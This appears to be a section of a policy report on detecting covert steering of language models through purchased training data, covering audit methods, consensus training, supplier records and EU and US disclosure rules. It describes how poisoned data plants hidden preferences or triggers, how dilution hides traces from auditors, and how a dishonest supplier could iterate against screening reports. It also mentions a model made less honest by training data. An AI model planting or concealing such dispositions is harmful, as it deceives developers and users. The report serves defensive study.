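An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for signs of a preference without having to guess which question would reveal it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same random web text before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the change in its activations over the first few words of 10,000 texts, then identified the words the average most resembled. They also added an amplified version of the change to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

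In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the closest words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", even though the text used for the comparison had nothing to do with cats.

The team then had an AI agent work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do. With the activation results and up to five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad aim of 91 percent of them. An agent without those results identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent described the details well for only 30 percent of the models.

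Mixing in unrelated data removes most of this advantage. When Minder and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated web text to the training data, the agents' average score was no higher than the mark for naming the general topic. In one model, a tenth as much web text was enough to hide the traces, although it also weakened what the model had learned. Ordinary chatbot training, which uses varied examples, left few or no traces. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes an open model on a single purchased dataset much better than a laboratory that mixes many datasets.

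The 91 percent may also depend on how the researchers made their test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the traces became harder to read when researchers regenerated the training data by a different process, and varied with the training method and the model used for comparison. A disposition that appears only after a trigger could also be harder to find, because random web text may never contain the trigger.

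### What the supplier's records could reveal

People learned about the hidden parts of the earlier influence campaigns from documents. The inquiry that began in 1928 obtained the power companies' letters and accounts, and disclosure rules required the Israeli chatbot contracts to be filed publicly. The Confederate campaigners published their own criteria.

Records of how training data was produced could be just as revealing. Nobody could find the hidden preference by reading the 52,000 answers in *Phantom Transfer*, but it was written in the teacher model's system prompt. A buyer with an accurate log of that prompt could have found the preference without statistical tests. For data written by people, the equivalent records would be the workers' instructions, the scoring rubric and any changes to either. If the supplier steered a model by selecting genuine examples, the buyer would also need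 to see the examples the supplier rejected.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that wrote it, called the teacher. The teacher's preference should be stronger and easier to find than any preference left in a student model trained on the data. But the auditor would have to test the teacher with the same system prompt the supplier used, because in most of these experiments the teacher had no special preference without it.

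Suppliers write most of these records themselves and can falsify them or leave things out. Unlike the federal investigators, a private buyer normally sees only what the supplier chooses or has agreed to show. Missing records are still useful evidence, because a buyer has reason to examine data more closely when the supplier cannot explain who or what wrote it.

### Training with and without one supplier

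If a developer knows which examples came from which supplier, it can train one model on the full mixture and another on the same mixture with one supplier's data replaced by clean data of the same kind, then compare the two. Replacing the data is better than removing it, because a model trained on fewer legal questions, for instance, might change for reasons unrelated to steering. The comparison can also reveal a disposition that appears only when one supplier's data is combined with another's.

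Replacing each supplier's data in turn becomes expensive as the number of suppliers grows. A developer with 20 suppliers would need to train 21 models, one with all the original data and one for each replacement. If two suppliers had similar biases, replacing either one's data might change little, and testing every combination of the 20 would take more than a million runs. Developers could save money by testing small models or only the fine-tuning stage, but the results might not hold for the finished system.

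Random variation is another problem, because two models trained on the same data can still differ. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 33 percent of its answers after training on one dataset with a random tenth deleted, but in only 10 percent when the word filter had removed about 4 percent of the dataset instead. The filter was hardly better than random deletion, so chance probably explains much of the gap. If the developer trains *k* models with the supplier's data and *k* without it, and asks each model *n* questions, the standard error of the difference in percentage points is about

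√[(2/*k*) × (*σ*² + *p*(100 − *p*)/*n*)]

where *σ* is the typical variation between repeated training runs and *p* is the percentage of answers that show the bias. Suppose *σ* is 3 points, *p* is 50 and *n* is 1,000:

| Models trained on each side | Standard error | Smallest shift likely to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | About 10 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | About 3 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | About 1 point |

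The last column is twice the standard error. More questions would help only a little, because with one model on each side, even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4.2 points. A one-point bias in a widely used model could therefore be too expensive to confirm.

The developer also has to choose what to measure. If it tests 200 attitudes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about ten will appear to have shifted even if none has. It can retrain the model and retest those ten, but a bias on a subject outside the 200 will go unnoticed.

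Auditors can compare models' weights without choosing test questions in advance. *SilentCall* (2026) compares models that secretly misuse software tools with similar models trained without the altered half of the data. The altered models' weights had moved further from the original model's, even after the same number of training steps. Auditors need to know how the suspect model was trained to make a fair comparison, and they can't tell from the extra distance what the model learned.

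### Looking for a trait shared by several datasets

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use model weights to identify the trait itself. They train copies of one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, but all of them should pass on the teacher's hidden preference about equally. They then look for the direction in which the weights move most consistently across the copies.

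An invented example shows why consistency can matter more than size:

| Dataset | Movement towards the preference | Movement towards coding skill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2 |
| B | 1.1 | 8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 0.8 | 5 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.015 | 7.5 |
| Mean divided by variance | 66.7 | 0.53 |

Coding skill has the larger average change, but dividing by the variance makes the preference stand out. The full method calculates *S*⁻¹*d*, where *d* is the average change in the weights and *S* is a matrix that also accounts for changes that rise and fall together. The auditor then amplifies this direction in the model and reads the output. Egan and colleagues recovered preferences for animals this way without specifying what to look for, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with little loss of ability.

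A buyer could apply this method to several batches from one supplier. It would be less useful across many suppliers if only one had altered its data, because the trait would be missing from most of the datasets. The method also always finds some consistent direction, which might only reflect a supplier's habit of writing short answers.

Cho and colleagues found that stereotypes passed to student models strongly through stories but hardly at all through maths. A supplier's maths data could therefore make a serious bias look inconsistent. This gives reason to doubt Egan and colleagues' argument that traits which pass unevenly are less dangerous because students do not acquire them reliably.

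### What each method needs

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on single examples | Odd trigger words and openly slanted text | Preferences spread over many ordinary answers | An AI judge or comparison data |
| Log-linear scores | A suspected bias across a dataset | Biases nobody thought to test | A named suspicion and a well-matched model |
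| Persona vectors | A suspected trait in ordinary text | Traits carried by number lists | A named trait and access to a model's activations |
| Closest-word search | The topic of a bias in fully altered data | Whether the data favours or opposes it | Clean answers to the same questions |
| Concept analysis | Unsuspected patterns in preferred answers | Rare patterns | Preferred and rejected answers, and a model's activations |
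| Data attribution | Examples that may have caused a known behaviour | Behaviours nobody has noticed | The training data and the model's weights |
| Direct questioning | Plain preferences on the subjects asked about | Triggered or obscure preferences | Permission to query the model |
| Activity comparison | Effects of narrow fine-tuning, even on number lists | Effects of diluted data | The model before and after training |
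| Training with and without a supplier | Any measured shift caused by that supplier's data | Small shifts and biases that suppliers share | Data labelled by supplier and many training runs |
| Shared direction in the weights | A trait present in all the datasets | Traits that pass unevenly | Several varied datasets and one starting model |
| Supplier's records | Hidden instructions and undisclosed AI use | Anything left out or falsified | Access to complete, honest records |

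## What developers, suppliers and governments can do

A buyer sees only the records that a supplier agrees to show, so the first protections belong in the contract. Others apply when the developer mixes the data, trains on it and releases the model. Researchers have tested few of these protections, and the case for the rest is based on the earlier influence campaigns and on how the laboratory methods work.

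### What suppliers can disclose

A contract can require the supplier to name its owners and anyone else who paid for a dataset. This guards against hidden sponsorship, as in the 1926 pamphlet on Ontario's electricity. Naming funders takes little effort, but it helps only if the buyer cares. Rochester's school superintendent knew that utilities had helped to pay for a schoolbook and still saw no propaganda in it. The educators' committee of 1929 would have kept out any material meant to bring someone profit. A developer can't go that far, because nearly all its suppliers sell for profit, but it can ask whether a funder has a stake in the subjects the data covers.

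The supplier can also list its subcontractors, including recruiters such as the one that found Katya. This list would not reveal people who work under bought accounts. Catching them requires identity checks, which would mean more surveillance of workers who already have monitoring software on their computers.

Records of AI use would probably reveal the most. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each synthetic example. The record also has to include the system prompt, because that was the only thing that distinguished the altered answers in *Phantom Transfer* from the clean ones.

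Suppliers can protect these records, and the data itself, with digital signatures. Software computes a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters even one character, and the supplier signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The buyer can then check that the file is the one the supplier signed. This is an easy defence against an intruder who uses stolen credentials to change a dataset, provided the intruder hasn't also stolen the key. It doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who can simply sign slanted data. Banerjee and Aarne say that researchers still need to work out how a supplier could credibly prove the integrity of its data.

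Audit rights let the buyer check whether the records are true. An auditor could give a sample of the questions to the declared model, using the declared prompt, and check whether its answers resemble the delivered ones. The auditor could also ask for the workers' instructions and the examples the supplier rejected. Audits cost far more than paperwork. A supplier that serves rival laboratories can't let one see another's orders, so its auditor would probably have to be an outsider.

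### Limits on each supplier's share

Once the data arrives, the developer can limit how much of the training mixture comes from any one supplier. Clean answers in the training mixture weakened the hidden preference in *Phantom Transfer*, so a limit should help against that method. The limit would do little against a secret trigger, which may need only a few hundred documents. It should also apply to each subject separately, because a supplier with a small share of the total can still provide most of the data on a subject that little other data covers.

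More suppliers also mean more chances that one of them is dishonest. If each had a 1 percent chance of altering its data, independently of the others, a developer with 20 suppliers would have an 18 percent chance of receiving some altered data:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With two suppliers, the chance of an attempt would be about 2 percent. Spreading orders therefore makes an attempt more likely but limits each one to a smaller share of the data. This helps against a preference that clean data dilutes, but is counterproductive against a trigger.

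### Learning only what the sources agree on

Several suppliers are more useful if they all provide data for the same task, because the developer can then compare what each dataset teaches. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, built a training method on this idea. They expect independent datasets to share the skill that the developer ordered but not each other's unwanted effects. The method has three steps:

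1. Train a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. Replace the suppliers' answers with new ones that the teachers write jointly, using a rule that favours what they agree on.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

One version of the rule compares every teacher with the base model, word by word. If all the teachers make a word more probable, the rule keeps the smallest increase. If all of them make it less probable, it keeps the smallest decrease. Otherwise the word keeps its original probability. In this invented example, supplier C is promoting a bank called Northbank:

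| Next word | Base model | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Kept by the rule | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 40% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50 | 56% |
| Northbank | 20% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 20 | 22% |
| Perhaps | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20 | 22% |

Averaging the three teachers would have raised Northbank to 28 percent. But if all three had put it at 45 percent, the rule would have kept the whole increase.

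In one test, Narang and colleagues gave two teachers examples that ended with a joke, along with number lists that passed on a preference for pandas or eagles. The student added the joke ending to 86 percent of its answers, while its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

In a more practical test, four teacher models learned to classify users' requests by purpose, and up to three of them were also trained on bad medical advice. The student models classified 86 to 88 percent of requests correctly, compared with 66 percent for the base model. Between 2.5 and 5 percent of their medical answers were bad, even when three of the four teachers had been trained on bad advice. A single model trained on all the data together also learned to classify requests, but it picked up more of the bad advice.

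These results are promising but limited. Each medical figure comes from 80 answers, so 5 percent means four bad ones. The four teachers also learned the classification task from identical data, whereas real suppliers' data would differ in wording and coverage. Requiring all teachers to agree can then remove a skill that only some of them learned. When three of the four had learned the joke ending, requiring all four to agree produced no joke endings in 128 answers, while requiring only three produced them in 104. But in the medical test, when three teachers had learned from bad advice, requiring only three to agree produced 36 bad answers out of 80.

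The method doesn't remove a bias that enough sources share. Suppliers can share one without conspiring, since their workers may all be pasting answers from the same chatbot. Narang and colleagues point out that one actor could also sell through several companies. Nobody has tested the method against suppliers who know its rule and write data to suit it. The developer therefore needs to know each supplier's owners, subcontractors and use of AI before it can call its sources independent.

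The method also requires an extra model for every supplier and discards the suppliers' own wording. A laboratory that has paid experts to write careful answers may not want to replace those answers with a model's.

### Rubrics, final tests and recalls

When developers train a model on ratings, they can write the rubric themselves or have experts from a second supplier review it. The Confederate groups' Measuring Rod illustrates the risk of letting an interested party set the criteria, but it is a historical parallel and doesn't test the remedy. Developers often buy rubrics because their own staff lack the expertise to write them, so a second review is probably more realistic.

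The developer should then test the complete mixture, because some altered data, such as Clarke and colleagues' number lists, has an effect only when combined with other data. This test is one of the most expensive protections because it requires repeated training runs.

Developers will still discover some problems only after release, as happened with the business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. The developer then needs to know which examples came from the supplier, which models trained on them, and which later models trained on those models' outputs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the data, storing the logs where nobody can rewrite them, and requiring more than one person to approve changes.

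Good records make a recall possible, but to remove what the model has learned from suspect data, the developer has to go back to a copy saved before that data was used and repeat the later training without it. This takes much less computing if the data was used late in fine-tuning than if it was used in pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that saving everything about every training step would take too much storage, and that many of their measures slow work enough to deter companies.

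### Fine-tuning services

A small company that fine-tunes a private copy of a model may have a single data supplier and nobody who can inspect the result. The service that does the training has both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it is better placed to look for changes. OpenAI's service accepted the *Phantom Transfer* data, so screening for unsafe content is not enough. Comparing the two models' activations is more promising, because this method suits single, narrow datasets, which many customers bring. The service could also ask both models a fixed set of questions about countries, companies and public figures, then send the customer a list of the largest changes.

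The service should report the changes instead of blocking them, because only the customer knows which preferences it meant to add. It seems sensible for the supplier to be responsible for its disclosures, the service for an honest comparison, and the customer for deciding whether to release the model to its users. The comparison would add a small cost to each job. A dishonest supplier could also open an account and use the reports to revise a dataset until one came back clean, so the comparison can't replace checks on the supplier.

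### Public summaries of training data

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, but the level of detail depends on the source:

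| Training data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Web pages it scraped | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Commercially licensed archives | Whether it has licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| AI-generated data made for the developer | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about the model |
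| Answers and ratings commissioned from people | A description in words |

The summary is therefore most detailed about the open web and least detailed about paid suppliers. A developer could describe Katya's work without naming Mercor, its funders or the instructions it gave her. The entry on AI-generated data is the most useful here, although it doesn't require developers to disclose the system prompt. Developers also can't report a chatbot that contractors used in secret. These gaps make sense because the law is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

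These rules don't apply to most customers of fine-tuning services. A company that modifies a model enough to legally become its provider only has to describe the data it added.

Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five summaries in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five was a Microsoft document that was not labelled as a summary under the Act. Another, from Bria AI, scored 87 percent for transparency but disclosed relatively little, because Bria used only licensed data and the template has few questions about licensed data. A developer can evidently score well without telling readers who supplied its data.

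On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

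A California law, AB 2013, has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. Developers must say where their data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Hattingh notes in a legal commentary that Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. The law requires only a high-level summary, so developers can leave suppliers unnamed here too.

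### American guidance and purchasing rules

No U.S. federal law requires developers to trace their training data. In May 2025, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in the U.S. and abroad published voluntary guidance that recommends tracking where data comes from and digitally signing datasets. Those steps mainly protect an honest supplier's data from tampering.

Federal purchasing rules deal with the model's values more directly. A White House order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract clause to put this into practice. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares two drafts of the clause. The March 2026 draft only required contractors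 to make commercial efforts to meet the neutrality principles, but the June draft requires them to "ensure" compliance. It also lists the selection of training data and fine-tuning among the ways someone might introduce ideological content.

The GSA took comments on that draft until 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft would pass duties down only to subcontractors in certain roles, which PubKGroup lists as developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. A company that only sells training data does not obviously fit any of them. The contractor could therefore have to guarantee a neutral model while its data suppliers had no duties under the draft.

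### Four proposals from Banerjee and Aarne

Banerjee and Aarne think companies will not invest enough in these protections without help, and they want the US government to do four things.

- **Stage attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private security firms tried to alter training data on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.
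- **Write voluntary standards.** The standards agency NIST would set three levels of protection, from defence against about ten skilled people with $1 million to defence against a state that commits 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The standards would cover data provenance.
- **Share warnings.** The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies exchange information about attacks, with legal protection against antitrust claims.
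- **Pay for research.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, to work on detecting altered models, securing the systems that train them, and safely using models that nobody fully trusts.

The warning centre would help because a developer that finds a slanted dataset may now drop the supplier without warning its rivals, who could then buy the same data. The staged attacks would test whether altered data survives a commercial developer's filters and training, on which there is almost no evidence today. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that test systems are realistic enough, but staging an attack on a real training run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars.

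The proposed membership of the centre does not include data suppliers. If they joined, honest firms could report strange orders or break-ins, but a dishonest one would also learn what the others had noticed. Separate channels for suppliers' reports would reduce that risk.

### Disagreement about neutral values

People disagree about what an unbiased model would say, so a rule against bias may only impose the views of whoever enforces it. The GSA's March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden "ideological dogma", and its June draft dropped the example but kept the ban. A contractor that has to ensure compliance would have a strong incentive to train its model towards whatever officials currently consider neutral. Mississippi's 1904 law also required schoolbooks to be "fair and impartial". Banerjee and Aarne, who favour neutrality rules for government purchases,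 concede that official assessments of bias easily become political.

A developer can look for covert steering without settling this dispute. It knows how it wants its model to behave, so it can check whether one supplier's data moved the model away from that. A hidden push towards Northbank is wrong because someone concealed it, even if Northbank is a good bank. This approach works less well on subjects where the developer has no stated view, because someone still has to decide which changes are worth investigating.

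### Trade secrets, small suppliers and nationality

xAI has sued to overturn California's law, which it calls a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in the complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief on the other side, which argues that large companies control what the public can learn about systems it increasingly depends on.

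The objection gives some reason not to publish every detail. Attackers could also use a public list of suppliers to choose whom to break into. But most protection against steering doesn't require publication. The buyer needs to see the supplier's prompts and instructions and know who funds it, and an auditor or regulator can see the same information in confidence.

Checks may also favour large suppliers. A $50,000 audit would take 5 percent of a $1 million order but only 0.05 percent of a $100 million one. Exempting small suppliers would give attackers a way in, since even a small order can contain enough altered data to plant a trigger in a model. It would be better for buyers to pay for the audits. They also lose if small suppliers disappear, because a method based on agreement between sources needs several independent ones.

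Governments may distrust suppliers because of their nationality. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reports that the GSA's March draft prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". Contractors objected in CGP's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that even American companies use training data from abroad. The June draft replaced some of these restrictions with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States.

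A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to whose interests it serves. American companies ran the utilities' schoolbook campaign, and American firms carry out Israel's chatbot contracts. Foreign control still matters, because states have the strongest motives and the most money for covert steering. A rule requiring every supplier to disclose who funds it and who can legally give it orders would identify an American firm working for a foreign government, and would give an independent foreign firm a fair chance to sell its data.
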